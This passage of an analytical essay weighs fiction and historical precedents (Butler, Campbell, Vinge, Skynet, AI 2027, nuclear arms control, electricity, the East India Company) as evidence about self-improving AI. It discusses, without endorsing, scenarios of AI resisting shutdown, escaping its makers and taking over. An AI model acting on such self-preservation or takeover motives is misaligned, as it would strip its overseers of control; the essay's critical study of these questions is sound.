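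Still, a story about human concerns can also illustrate a problem that artificial minds might have. Čapek's robots stand for workers, but the burning of the manuscript is also a clear case of a population that depends on knowledge it lacks. Wiener used Goethe's broom to make a real point about reaction time, which holds whatever Goethe meant the broom to stand for. Hermann's argument is most useful for deciding which parts of a story to distrust. Resentment, loneliness and the wish to be master are in the stories because the audience is human, and they are poor guides to what an AI system will want. The mechanical parts, such as a forehead out of reach, a forgotten word or a promise that does not bind the next creature, hardly depend on what the machine feels, so they are better candidates for comparison. Hermann also held that the real risks do not come from machines acting on their own,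 but the behaviour of AI agents since she wrote has made that harder to defend.

### The stories against the four features

None of these stories has all four features. Superiority across many fields and self-improvement are missing or incomplete in every one, and only Frankenstein's creature improves himself at all. Most stories about machines that design better machines are later and less famous. The table's last column gives what ends the danger, which is usually someone or something a superintelligence would not have to fear.

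| Story | Superiority across many fields | Self-improvement | Aims of its own | Cheap copying | What ends the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golem of Chełm | no, only size and strength | no, it grows, but not by its own work | no | no | the rabbi's trick with the shoes |
| Golem of Prague | no, only strength | no | doubtful: blind rage, or loyalty to the Sabbath | no | the rabbi removes the holy name |
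| The Sorcerer's Apprentice | no | no | no | yes, when the boy splits the broom | the sorcerer comes home |
| Midas | no, the wish has no mind | no | no | no | the god takes back his gift |
| Talus | no, only strength | no | no | no | his owner restrains him, when he bothers to |
| *Frankenstein* | partly: body, cunning and speed of learning | partly: he educates himself but builds no successor | yes | no | Victor dies, and the creature goes off to die |
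| *R.U.R.* | partly: strength and memory, but no invention | no | yes, after the scientist's changes | yes, until the manuscript burns | the robots wear out |

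## Stories that try to portray a mind improving itself

A few writers imagined machines that make better machines. Samuel Butler raised the idea a century before Good's paper, and John W. Campbell and Isaac Asimov both wrote stories in which machines design their own successors. Nearly everyone who tried struggled because no author can write out the thoughts of a mind much cleverer than their own.

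### Butler's machines, which people improve

Butler, an English writer, was raising sheep in New Zealand when he wrote *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter that the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed under the name "Cellarius". He proposed that machines were a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever and evolving much faster than plants or animals. In his account, their usefulness to people took the place of natural selection. He thought people were creating their own successors by making machines better and better at regulating themselves, and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

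No machine in the letter designs anything. Butler writes that the breeding of machines "will remain always in our hands", and he expects machines to treat people kindly because machines would die out without people. He then partly retracts this, saying that machines already help to make machines and that people would like nothing better than to see "a fertile union between two steam engines". If that ever happened, the machines would lose their reason to be kind. Butler ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, they are already slaves.

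Butler explains in a later preface to *Erewhon* (1872) that he wrote the letter before any other part of the novel. The narrator visits a country that has destroyed its advanced machines, and he translates *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise that persuaded it to do so. Its writer fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which [machines] are becoming something very different", rather than any existing machine. He also answers the objection that machines can't reproduce. Very few creatures produce their own kind directly, he argues, since a butterfly lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar and then a chrysalis before there is another butterfly. By that standard, a machine that makes parts for a different machine already has the beginnings of a reproductive system.

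The treatise also contains an early statement of the problem that later writers faced. Its writer says that a new kind of mind might arise, as different from present minds as an animal's is from a plant's, but that trying to define it would be absurd because human experience would not help us conceive of it. Butler mostly follows this advice. The 1863 letter does describe the future machines as calm and free of envy, ambition and guilt, but this only lists human failings that they would lack.

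### Machines that design their successors

*The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932), a pulp magazine story, contains almost all of the loop that Good described in 1965. Machines support two million idle humans until invaders arrive from another star with a beam that kills everything alive. To find a defence, the machines spend a day building a new machine, F-1, that combines their knowledge. A human scientist daydreams aloud about the hydrogen atom, and F-1 uses this hint to develop a new source of energy and build a better machine, F-2. The effort wrecks F-1. F-2 decides that repairs are not worthwhile, since its own type is better, and takes F-1 apart. F-2 later builds a power plant nearly 500 feet high and uses it to create a mind of pure force, shaped like a small glowing ball.

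That ball tells F-2 that things made of matter are inefficient and then fires at it. F-2 destroys the ball with a stronger beam from the power plant and tries again the same night. The next ball is benevolent and sends the invaders home unharmed. Campbell never explains why it turned out better, and the only change he mentions is that another machine floats beside F-2 while it works. F-2 also survives because the hostile ball attacked while the power plant was still stronger. The benevolent ball doubles in size within moments, so a hostile one that had waited that long might have won. The story's apparent lesson, that a bad first attempt can be corrected, therefore depends on the bad mind revealing itself at once.

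F-2, the last of an outdated type, tells the story 125,000 years later. When it tries to probe the new mind, its thoughts are "brushed away, as inconsequential". The new mind, a benevolent ball, speaks a few solemn sentences. It tells the invaders that its intelligence is beyond their comprehension, and it turns their flagship inside out without breaking it. The reader sees that it is powerful but learns nothing about how it thinks.

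Asimov's *The Last Question* (1956) spreads machine self-improvement over ten trillion years. In 2061, a giant computer called Multivac already adjusts and corrects itself, because no human could adjust it quickly enough. Two drunk technicians ask it whether anyone can reverse entropy, the running-down of the universe, and it answers that it has insufficient data. Later generations put the same question to its successors and get the same reply. By the time people have spread through all the galaxies, each computer spends a million years or more gathering what it needs to design and build a better one.

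Asimov covers that whole loop in a single paragraph and describes the computers' size instead. Multivac's face is miles long, a later machine is a thousand feet across, its successor is a globe two feet wide, and the last is not in space. Butler had noticed the same shrinking in clocks and watches. A reader can picture a machine shrinking but has to take Asimov's word that its mind is growing, because the computers give the same answer until the end. Then, when all the people have merged with the last computer and the stars are dead, it works out how to reverse entropy and says "Let there be light!", but Asimov doesn't explain the method.

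The biggest assumption in *The Last Question* is that every computer passes on both its data and its goal of serving people and answering their question. The assumption is easy to miss because nothing goes wrong in the story. In a real series of AI models, the goal could fade by mistake, as might the maternal instinct that Hinton proposes for AI.

### Minds that work on themselves

In the Polish writer Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, as summarized on Wikipedia, a military supercomputer becomes conscious and starts to raise its own intelligence. It pauses so that it can still talk to humans before it loses all contact with them, and lectures them on evolution and on itself. Golem also describes another computer, Honest Annie, whose intellect far exceeds its own. At the end Golem leaves the human world, a departure that the *Golem XIV* page on Lem.pl, the writer's official website, calls "inexplicable".

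The pause is an ingenious way to explain why a superhuman mind would speak in sentences that a human could have written: Golem is simplifying its speech for its audience. But Lem still wrote those sentences, and he said that many of Golem's views on the accidental origin of humanity were his own, "only expressed with more emphasis and pathos", though he did not share its low opinion of human emotions. If a reader finds the lectures brilliant, that is evidence of Lem's own intelligence.

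Lem's better idea was that a mind need not have a personality. He came to this view while writing the lectures, and he had Golem say that imitating a personality would constrain it. Lem tried to create Golem without the human motives of Frankenstein's creature and Čapek's robots, which may be why the book is mostly lectures and has so little plot.

Ted Chiang's 1991 story "Understand" is narrated by a man who improves his own mind. The narrator, Leon Greco, suffers brain damage after falling through ice, and doctors give him a hormone that regrows nerve cells. It also makes him more intelligent than he was before, and he steals another dose. Later he improves further through his own work, by learning to observe and rewrite his thinking. He eventually meets Reynolds, another former patient who is about as intelligent as he is. Greco wants to understand everything for its own sake, while Reynolds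 wants to save the world. They understand each other perfectly but still fight, and Reynolds kills Greco with a spoken word.

The early part of the story is convincing because the reader can check Greco's gains. He remembers more, reads faster and sees through the people who are following him. Later he designs a new language because no existing one can express his thoughts, but the reader never sees a word of it. From then on, Chiang can only have Greco report in ordinary English that he thinks in a way it can't express.

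### The story Vinge could not sell

Vernor Vinge, an American novelist and computer scientist, explained the difficulty of portraying a self-improving mind especially well, partly because an editor had made him confront it. As a high-school student in 1962, he planned an important story about the first human whose mind is linked to a computer, but he began by writing about an experimental animal. In "Bookworm, Run!", reprinted with his comments in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, a chimpanzee named Norman has a computer for part of his brain and accidentally gains access to every file the American government owns. He escapes from the most secure base in the country and eludes an army for several hours.

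Norman knows more than any human but has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old. He takes his plans from adventure novels, and his mind breaks down when he gets too far from his computer. With these limits, he is a character a teenager could write. At the end, a general explains that the invention must never be tried on a man because people "can't outthink that which, by definition, is smarter". Then he learns that the Soviets have already wired up a dog. The general sees that this invention, unlike earlier ones, increases the capacity to invent, which is Good's argument.

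Vinge never wrote the sequel about the human. He once tried something similar and sent it to Campbell, who ran the magazine *Astounding* and had created F-2. The rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that a writer should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He added that a writer could also make them senile, a possibility Campbell had missed.

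Campbell's rule is a little too strict. Authors can make a character seem cleverer than themselves by spending a month on a reply the character gives in a second, looking up facts the character simply knows, and arranging the plot so that the character's guesses turn out to be right. But they can't give the character an idea that they would never have themselves.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) made much the same distinction. Vinge called a human-level mind running at great speed "weakly superhuman", and used "strong superhumanity" for a mind of a different kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. A novelist with plenty of time can imitate weak superhumanity fairly well. Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence described this weak kind, and that strong superhumanity was the better guide to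 what would follow.

In the essay, Vinge also expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, after which events would pass beyond human understanding. He called that point the Singularity and wrote that science-fiction writers had perhaps felt it first, as "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed godlike minds millions of years away, but their most careful extrapolations now reached the unknowable within decades. When Vinge asked what would happen a month or two after the Singularity, he wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" and offered the rise of humankind.

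Writers still had to fill their books. In a 2003 interview with the journalist Jayme Lynn Blaschke, Vinge listed some of the ways round the wall, including a disaster that knocks technology back, and said readers could often spot the place where an author had introduced something to keep the story intelligible. These are the usual methods, and each leaves out something that matters to a comparison with AI:

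| Method | Example | What it conceals |
|---|---|---|
| A narrator less clever than the machine | F-2 in *The Last Evolution* | how the machine reaches its decisions, and whether they are good ones |
| Silence | Asimov's computer, which repeats one sentence | whether there is any progress at all, since a broken machine would look the same |
| A mind that talks down | Golem's lectures | the thoughts it does not simplify |
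| Aftermath | Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, whose characters return to an empty Earth and can't tell what happened | the transition, when people might still have changed the outcome |
| A handicapped mind | Norman the chimpanzee | what the mind could do without its handicap |
| A law of nature that limits intelligence | the "Zones" in Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* | the chance that no such law exists |

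These methods all keep characters with human-level abilities central and useful to the story. Novelists give these characters time to act because the plot depends on it, so a reader who has encountered superhuman minds only in novels could easily conclude that a clever person will always have that time.

### Whether a story can count as evidence

In a 2007 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, made the general case against using fiction as evidence, which he had once caught himself doing. Someone had argued that linking brains to computers would not raise intelligence much, because the most advanced traveller in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that this character had lost most of his hardware. He then realised that he was defending the abilities of somebody who did not exist, and who was weak because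 Vinge had chosen to write him that way.

His main argument is that a story can't express uncertainty. A forecaster can give an event a 30 per cent chance, but a novelist has to decide whether it happens. The novelist must also add hundreds of details, and each one makes the whole story less likely. If a plot contains ten independent developments, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all ten happening is about 11 per cent. The plot feels more probable than that because it has a short name and people think of it as one thing.

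A famous plot also draws attention to one possible future without evidence for singling it out. Yudkowsky's example is *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules. There are vastly more possible futures than anyone could list, so it takes a great deal of evidence to single one out as worth discussing. Somebody who starts by asking whether AI will put people in capsules has chosen one without that evidence. The question also suggests a long war between two sides, which leads people to ask who will win. They are then less likely to ask what kinds of artificial mind are possible, or how much depends on the way people build them. A 2023 essay in *World Literature Today*, *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?*, describes another such bias, arguing that stories about murderous AI promise an epic future far more strongly than they warn against it.

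Yudkowsky thought that viewers treat a film more like a historical case from another planet than a prophecy. To them, it is something that happened once and might happen again. This explains why reminding people that a film is fiction does so little good.

*The Terminator* (1984), in which an American military network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors, is the film people bring up most often. Experts who dislike the comparison tend to say that a real AI would have no reason to hate anyone. The blogger skluug defends the comparison by arguing that Skynet doesn't hate anyone either. According to *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet's knowledge grows at a "geometric rate", its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it attacks them to keep itself running. Staying in operation is one of the subgoals that worry Hinton.

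The defence is right about Skynet's motive. Yudkowsky had been unfair to the film, which doesn't give Skynet a basic desire to be nasty. In a 2018 interview that skluug quotes, he complained about journalists who illustrate every article with the Terminator, and said that no sensible person expected computers to develop such a desire.

But the defence does not rebut Yudkowsky's 2007 essay. It shows only that the film agrees with an argument about AI that people have made on other grounds. Viewers must already know that argument to notice the agreement, so the film gives them no further reason to believe it. The real risk would be the same if the scriptwriters had made Skynet hate humanity. Yudkowsky's objection does apply to anyone who infers that a real AI will probably fight its operators because Skynet did. The film is acceptable as an illustration of a motive, provided the person using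 it goes on to give the argument.

The film is a much worse illustration of self-improvement. It mentions the "geometric rate" in half a sentence, and the rate has no effect on the plot. Skynet wakes up in 1997 and is losing the war by 2029. If its abilities had doubled only once a year, it would have become about four billion times as capable, yet it is still fighting people armed with guns. skluug concedes that the film makes the war a roughly even contest and that its machines never do anything very clever, and suggests that there would otherwise be no film. Campbell's rule applies again here, because the writers could say that Skynet became far more intelligent than people, but they couldn't show it and keep their hero alive.

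### Scenarios with numbers attached

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, looks like an answer to Yudkowsky's complaints. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI models take over more of the research that produces the next model. At each stage, *AI 2027* estimates how much faster the company's methods improve than they would without AI, from 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 to about 50 times by September 2027. By then, 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 are working at around 50 times human speed, equivalent to about 15 million researchers. Progress is only 50 times faster because the copies have to wait for computer chips to run their experiments on.

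A critic of *AI 2027* can argue that the factor of 50 is too high and work out how the dates would change. No earlier story in this tradition allows this kind of criticism. Campbell's F-1, for example, takes a day to become operational because that suits the plot.

In June 2025, a blogger who writes as titotal criticised the timelines in AI 2027. AI 2027 based them partly on the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and in one version of its model each doubling of that length took 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes four and a half, and the infinite series of doublings fits into 50 months. Chalmers's speed explosion works in the same way. Such a curve reaches infinity within a few years almost regardless of where it starts, so titotal objected that the predicted date came from the assumption and hardly depended on the data.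 The forecasters accepted some of the criticisms and changed the model.

By the end of 2025, the *AI 2027* team had built a new forecasting model. It put the full automation of coding three years or more later than the old model had, mainly because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Forecasters should revise their predictions in this way, though critics could see the change as a failed prophecy. No story can do the same, and Goethe's poem stays as it is however real machines behave. Revision would be worth little if the team could put off the end forever, but *AI 2027* also made predictions for the months just after publication. When the team graded those for 2025, it found that measurable progress had run at very roughly two-thirds of the pace in the scenario.

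The story form still caused some of the trouble that Yudkowsky described. AI 2027 uses the year its authors considered most likely for the crucial developments, but their middle estimates were later, and they published ranges alongside the story. A narrative has to pick one date, and this one put it in the title, so much of the debate was about whether 2027 was right. As in any novel, the details are also very unlikely to all happen together, such as a memo leaking in one particular month and one particular committee then holding a vote.

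The numbers also stop helping at the point where Vinge put his wall. They describe how quickly OpenBrain's models improve, but they give little indication of what a superintelligence would do. From late 2027 the scenario is mostly a story rather than a forecast in story form, and it relies on the older methods. Human officials read summaries they can't check, and the narrator briefly explains what the AI intends. In one of the two endings, the AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and in the other, a small group of people keeps control. *AI 2027* compares its task to predicting how a third world war would go, with even less precedent to rely on.

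Yudkowsky himself used fiction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares. Many of its chapters open with a parable. In one, intelligent birdlike aliens feel strongly that a proper nest contains a prime number of stones, and they wonder whether other minds would feel the same. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay gives no reason to object to this, because the parable makes no claim about what will happen. It shows that a preference can seem self-evident to those who have it and mean nothing to anyone else, and a reader can agree with that without believing in the aliens. Only evidence about training can show whether it would give an AI preferences as strange as these.

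The middle of the book is harder to defend in this way because it tells a long story about an AI named Sable that escapes from its makers and eventually destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares present Sable's route as one possibility among many. They are confident only of the ending, much as a beginner who plays a chess champion can expect to lose without foreseeing the moves. This is a sensible reply to Vinge because it shows that people can sometimes predict what a superior mind will achieve even when they can't follow its thoughts. But the prediction works for chess because everyone knows that the champion wants to win and that beginners lose to champions, whereas people still dispute what an AI would want and whether it would defeat humanity.

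Sable's story could still support the more modest claim that a takeover is possible. Two humans invented Sable's plan, so a much cleverer machine ought to find one at least as good. The claim then holds if every step of the plan would really work, which readers have to judge from what they know about computers and biology, since events in the plot can't settle it. The story doesn't show how likely a takeover is. It also can't be graded as Kokotajlo and his co-authors graded theirs, because Yudkowsky and Soares decline to say when a takeover would happen.

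## Past technologies and institutions as precedents

A comparison between AI and the nuclear arms race avoids the main fault of fictional evidence, which is that a writer chooses the outcome. But people still choose which historical events to compare with AI, and each event happened only once. The American plan for international control of atomic energy failed in 1946, and nobody can repeat the negotiations with different diplomats to find out why.

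### What nuclear history can teach

Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, then checked the reference lists of those she found. Each work had to be mainly about the risks or governance of AI, engage properly with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. Sceptics are probably under-represented, because a scholar who had studied the comparison and found nothing useful in it would have had little to recommend.

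Hatz sorted the works into four problem areas:

| Problem area | Nuclear material | Example of a lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Early development | from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at control | secrecy buys little time |
| International security | arms races and deterrence | closely matched rivals are especially dangerous |
| Institutions and agreements | inspections and arms control treaties | inspectors can check hardware more easily than software |
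| Domestic safety | regulation of nuclear power | developers should have to show that risks stay below a set threshold |

The lesson about secrecy comes partly from the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew that uranium could split. In 1939 he asked colleagues to stop publishing on fission so that Germany would not learn from their results. A French team published anyway. American journals began to hold back papers in 1940, and a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed the silence and wrote to Stalin about it. Katja Grace, whose study is in Hatz's review, judged that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success at best. Toby Ord, whose work is also in the review, concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build a powerful system, because rivals would be close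 behind even if security were as tight as at Los Alamos.

Ord's warning applies even more strongly to AI. The spies obtained a design, but the Soviet Union still needed uranium, reactors and years of work to turn it into a weapon. Someone who steals a trained model's files needs only enough computers to run it.

The usual example of a bold proposal that failed is the plan the American financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in 1946. An international body would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear work and done all the dangerous work itself. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working, and the Soviet Union, which had no bombs yet, rejected the plan. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, think the Soviets saw it as a way to make American dominance permanent. They contrast it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under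 which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. By then each superpower could destroy the other, and both had an interest in preventing more countries from getting the bomb.

This explanation includes the explicit link that Bartha requires, but the link may not hold for self-improving AI. Once a country had enough nuclear weapons to destroy its enemy's cities, another thousand bombs made little difference, so the country that was behind could catch up. Nobody knows of a similar point for AI. If each system speeds up work on the next, a lead of a few months could grow during negotiations, and the two sides might never become equally vulnerable.

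Others adapt the theory of deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, neither superpower dared to attack because the other could still strike back. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed an AI version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The timing differs, because nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone would notice, while sabotage has to come before the project succeeds. Rivals would need to know that a company's AI had started training its own successor with little human help, but the company's data centre might look much the same from outside as it did when it was serving customers.

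### Inspectors, uranium and chips

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors told a banned missile from a permitted one. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The warheads differed, so experts built a detector that told the missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off. Nobody has an instrument that can separate a safe AI model from a dangerous one in this way. Researchers study the inner workings of models, but their methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

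Fujimoto and Benz also take three differences between nuclear weapons and AI from an earlier article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Governments led the development of the bomb, while private companies lead that of AI. Bombs are physical objects that require large plants, while AI is digital. Nuclear weapons changed over decades, more slowly than AI, so negotiators had time to finish a treaty before it was out of date. Critics of the comparison add that AI has uses throughout the economy, so giving up advanced AI would change how a country's hospitals and offices work in a way that giving up nuclear weapons would not.

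All of this makes it hard to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Many of the works in Hatz's review discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most of them stress its limits, including the agency's own trouble with enforcement. Several propose controlling advanced chips instead, much as the agency tracks uranium. But the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, because the main techniques are well known and a rival state can match the best systems within months.

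The comparison between AI chips and nuclear material is partly right. Training a leading model takes a vast number of chips, which few companies can make. But running a finished model takes far fewer, and chips give off no radiation for an inspector to detect. Controls on chips could therefore delay a self-improving system more easily than they could stop one from spreading.

Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful without a close likeness. It gives scholars a vocabulary for rivalry between states, shows them which policies failed, and makes radical proposals respectable because serious people once made similar ones. Stafford and colleagues, whose work she reviews, built a mathematical model that combines a nuclear arms race with a patent race. In the model, safety work can increase the danger by encouraging competitors to release less mature systems sooner.

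She is right about the vocabulary and the radical proposals, which work as hypotheses or illustrations, but a warning needs a closer likeness than she allows. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a reason to avoid a similar plan for AI only if the cause of that failure, a rival's fear of permanent inferiority, would recur. It probably would, but the two cases have to be closely alike in that respect, even if the technologies differ in others.

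The comparison with nuclear missiles cannot represent an artificial mind's aims, because missiles have none. Every treaty, inspection and threat of the Cold War worked by changing what people did with missiles. Such measures might persuade owners not to build a system, but they would not influence one that was pursuing a goal its owners had not intended.

### Printing, steam and electricity

Many people prefer to compare AI with a general-purpose technology, which spreads through most of the economy and prompts further inventions. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, for example, thinks AI has far more in common with electricity or the combustion engine than with any weapon. The RAND researcher Iskander Rehman cites this view in *Making sense of the AI revolution*, an essay for Engelsberg Ideas.

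Printing is a precedent for the disruption that cheap copying can cause. Rehman writes that the press sped up innovation, but also spread disinformation and state propaganda and helped inflame Europe's wars of religion. Gutenberg printed his Bible in the 1450s, but Martin Luther did not publish his theses against the Church until 1517, so anyone who assessed the press after thirty years would have missed its largest political effect. The analogy is limited because a press copies only what somebody has already written, while copying an AI model is more like copying the writer, since each copy can produce something new.

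Early steam pumps show that people can build a powerful machine before they understand it. Rehman takes this point from the science writer George Musser, who notes that the pumps came from tinkering, not from understanding thermodynamics. The theory followed more than a century later. Boilers sometimes exploded in the meantime, but the damage was local and engineers could learn from the wreckage. This precedent is reassuring about AI only if the damage from AI failures is just as local.

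Electricity is the main precedent for a new technology whose benefits were delayed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electricity hardly raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners who electrified saw little gain until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised people, which they could learn to do only through experience.

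### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same pattern. They call it a normal technology, but they count electricity and the internet as normal too, so they don't mean that it will be unimportant. They distinguish four stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns the methods into products, adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the slow change of organisations, laws and habits around it. A sudden advance in invention may not speed up the other stages.

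AlphaZero and self-driving cars are useful precedents because they improved through similar loops at very different speeds. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars collect better data as they drive better, but the process took more than two decades because each round put real people at risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual picture of superintelligence. They think the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have always gained from tools. They predict, for example, that AI won't be meaningfully better at forecasting elections than trained people, especially those working in teams with simple software. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that human evolution never selected for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think people are near the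 limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability was never a matter of biology, because it includes tools such as AI.

Under this reply, AI might never count as surpassing people, whatever it can do. A chess player with a computer can beat any unaided champion, but the player usually only has to copy the computer's moves. It would be odd to call the win a human achievement in chess, and even odder to treat it as proof that people remain in charge.

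In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment of transition. The guide went further and argued that even a system that improved itself would not become superintelligent, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the system. But in a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. This concession matters a great deal when comparing self-improving AI with electricity.

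The best reply to them is that a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the work that delayed the gains from electrifying factories. Those gains took decades because people had to redesign buildings, retrain workers and invent new routines, and a dynamo could not help with any of that. theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can eventually do everything a person can do, including managing other AIs. If it can, it would supply the labour whose scarcity caused the delay, and the comparison would fail Bartha's second condition.

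The four stages also matter less inside an AI company. The blog post *Lab vs. Life* notes that superintelligence in *AI 2027* develops in relative isolation in a laboratory, while progress in Narayanan and Kapoor's account depends on feedback from real use. A company that trains a model to write code can immediately use it to help build the next model, without waiting for banks or hospitals to change how they work. Anthropic, for example, adopted its own product very quickly and says Claude already writes most of its code.

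Still, cleverness and effort can't remove every delay. A drug trial has to last long enough for patients to get better or worse, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies would or should let AI developers experiment on people ever faster. Electricity is therefore a reasonable precedent for how quickly AI will change medicine, but a poor one for how quickly it will change AI research.

So far the spread of AI through the wider economy has looked fairly ordinary. At a historians' conference in November 2026, one speaker called people's adoption of generative AI so normal that it was boring, in remarks that How to Think About Technology (2026) published as *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*. The journalist Derek Thompson, who asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), accepts that its effects on jobs have been slow. He disagrees with Narayanan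 and Kapoor about danger, because AI systems acquire abilities that even their developers did not expect. A power station that produces more electricity does not also gain an unrelated ability, such as writing computer viruses.

In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that their argument about misuse did not depend on slow adoption, since an attacker can do harm without first reorganising a company. They rely instead on society's ability to strengthen its defences. That may be enough, but the forty-year delay of electricity isn't evidence that it will be.

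### Machines that helped to make better machines

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with technologies that spread slowly, but the closest historical parallels to self-improvement are older technologies that helped produce their own successors.

Machine tools are the purest case, because a lathe can make parts for another lathe. Around 1800 the London engineer Henry Maudslay built lathes in which a long screw guided the cutting tool. Any error in the guide screw reappeared in the screws the lathe cut, so copying alone would have passed on the faults and added new ones. Each generation became more accurate only because skilled workers measured and corrected the errors.

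Joseph Whitworth promoted a way of making metal plates flatter than anything already in the workshop. A worker compares three plates in pairs and scrapes away the high spots. Two plates can fit together perfectly when one bulges and the other is hollow, but all three can fit one another only if they are all flat. So a process can produce something better than its starting materials, provided it includes a reliable test of what "better" means. In Whitworth's workshop, people did the testing and scraping, and they also decided that flat plates were worth having.

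The steam engine helped produce its own fuel. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of a coal mine. Drained mines could go deeper and yield more coal, which could run more engines. The engine wasted so much fuel that it was rarely worth using except near a mine, where coal was cheap. This feedback loop produced more engines but didn't improve them. James Watt thought of the great improvement, a separate chamber for condensing the steam, in 1765, after puzzling over a model of Newcomen's engine that he was repairing.

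Watt's engine then became part of a second loop. It needed an accurate cylinder, which the ironmaster John Wilkinson could make with his new machine for boring iron. In 1776 one of Watt's first full-size engines began to blow air into Wilkinson's furnace, helping to make iron for later machines. Each technology removed an obstacle for the other, but Watt and Wilkinson had to see the connection. Such a loop can stall for decades until somebody thinks of the next step, as the half-century between Newcomen's engine and Watt's idea shows.

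Computers that help design chips come much closer to Good's argument, because they do some of the mental work. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and its designers could lay it out by hand. A large modern chip has tens of billions. No team could place and connect them without software, and that software runs on the previous generation of chips, so better chips help engineers design better chips.

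Yet for several decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, and the doublings did not speed up, even though design software improved enormously. Companies kept up this pace by employing many more researchers and building ever more expensive factories. In Chalmers's speed explosion, the designers run on the new chips and speed up with them, whereas faster computers don't make human engineers think faster.

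Suppose software takes over nine-tenths of the work on a new chip and does it instantly. If people still need as long as before for the remaining tenth, the project goes ten times faster, and better software can't speed it up further unless machines take over that tenth too. Fifty years of steady progress in chips are good evidence about improvement loops that include people, but they don't show what would happen without them. Even then, factories would limit the pace, because a new chip spends months in production however quickly it is designed.

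### Companies, markets and bureaucracies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, group AI with companies and markets, which do things no person could do alone, such as running an airline or supplying a city with food. They think it is a fundamental mistake to see large models mainly as intelligent agents. In their view, a model is a new way for people to use information that other people have gathered, like writing and printing before it.

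In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi liken language models to markets, bureaucracies and democracies, which all work by simplifying. A price reduces a bad harvest, a strike and a change of taste to one number, which a buyer can act on without knowing any of the causes. An official form similarly simplifies a person's life. A language model compresses an enormous body of text into statistical patterns, so somebody who asks it a question draws indirectly on the work of many authors. All these systems lose detail. A model that does well on average may do badly with unusual cases or small groups, just as a government office may have no form for an unusual family.

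Comparing AI to markets and bureaucracies corrects the habit of imagining superhuman ability as one brilliant person. It also shows that people can be in the power of a system that nobody fully understands. Farrell and Shalizi point out that people have long talked as though these institutions had intentions, and they think people now make the same mistake about AI.

But something without a mind can still behave as though it had aims its founders never gave it. The East India Company began in 1600 as a trading venture. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000 men and governed much of India. Parliament spent decades trying to supervise the company and took over its government of India only in 1858, after a great rebellion. People who say that society has already learned to control superhuman organisations should take into account the decades it took to control this one.

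Parliament could eventually act against the East India Company because the company consisted of people. It could summon directors and put officials on trial, and the company could do nothing unless its clerks and soldiers turned up for work. Every organisation so far has depended in this way on people, who get tired, disagree, resign and talk to journalists. A company of AI systems might have no employee who could refuse to cooperate.

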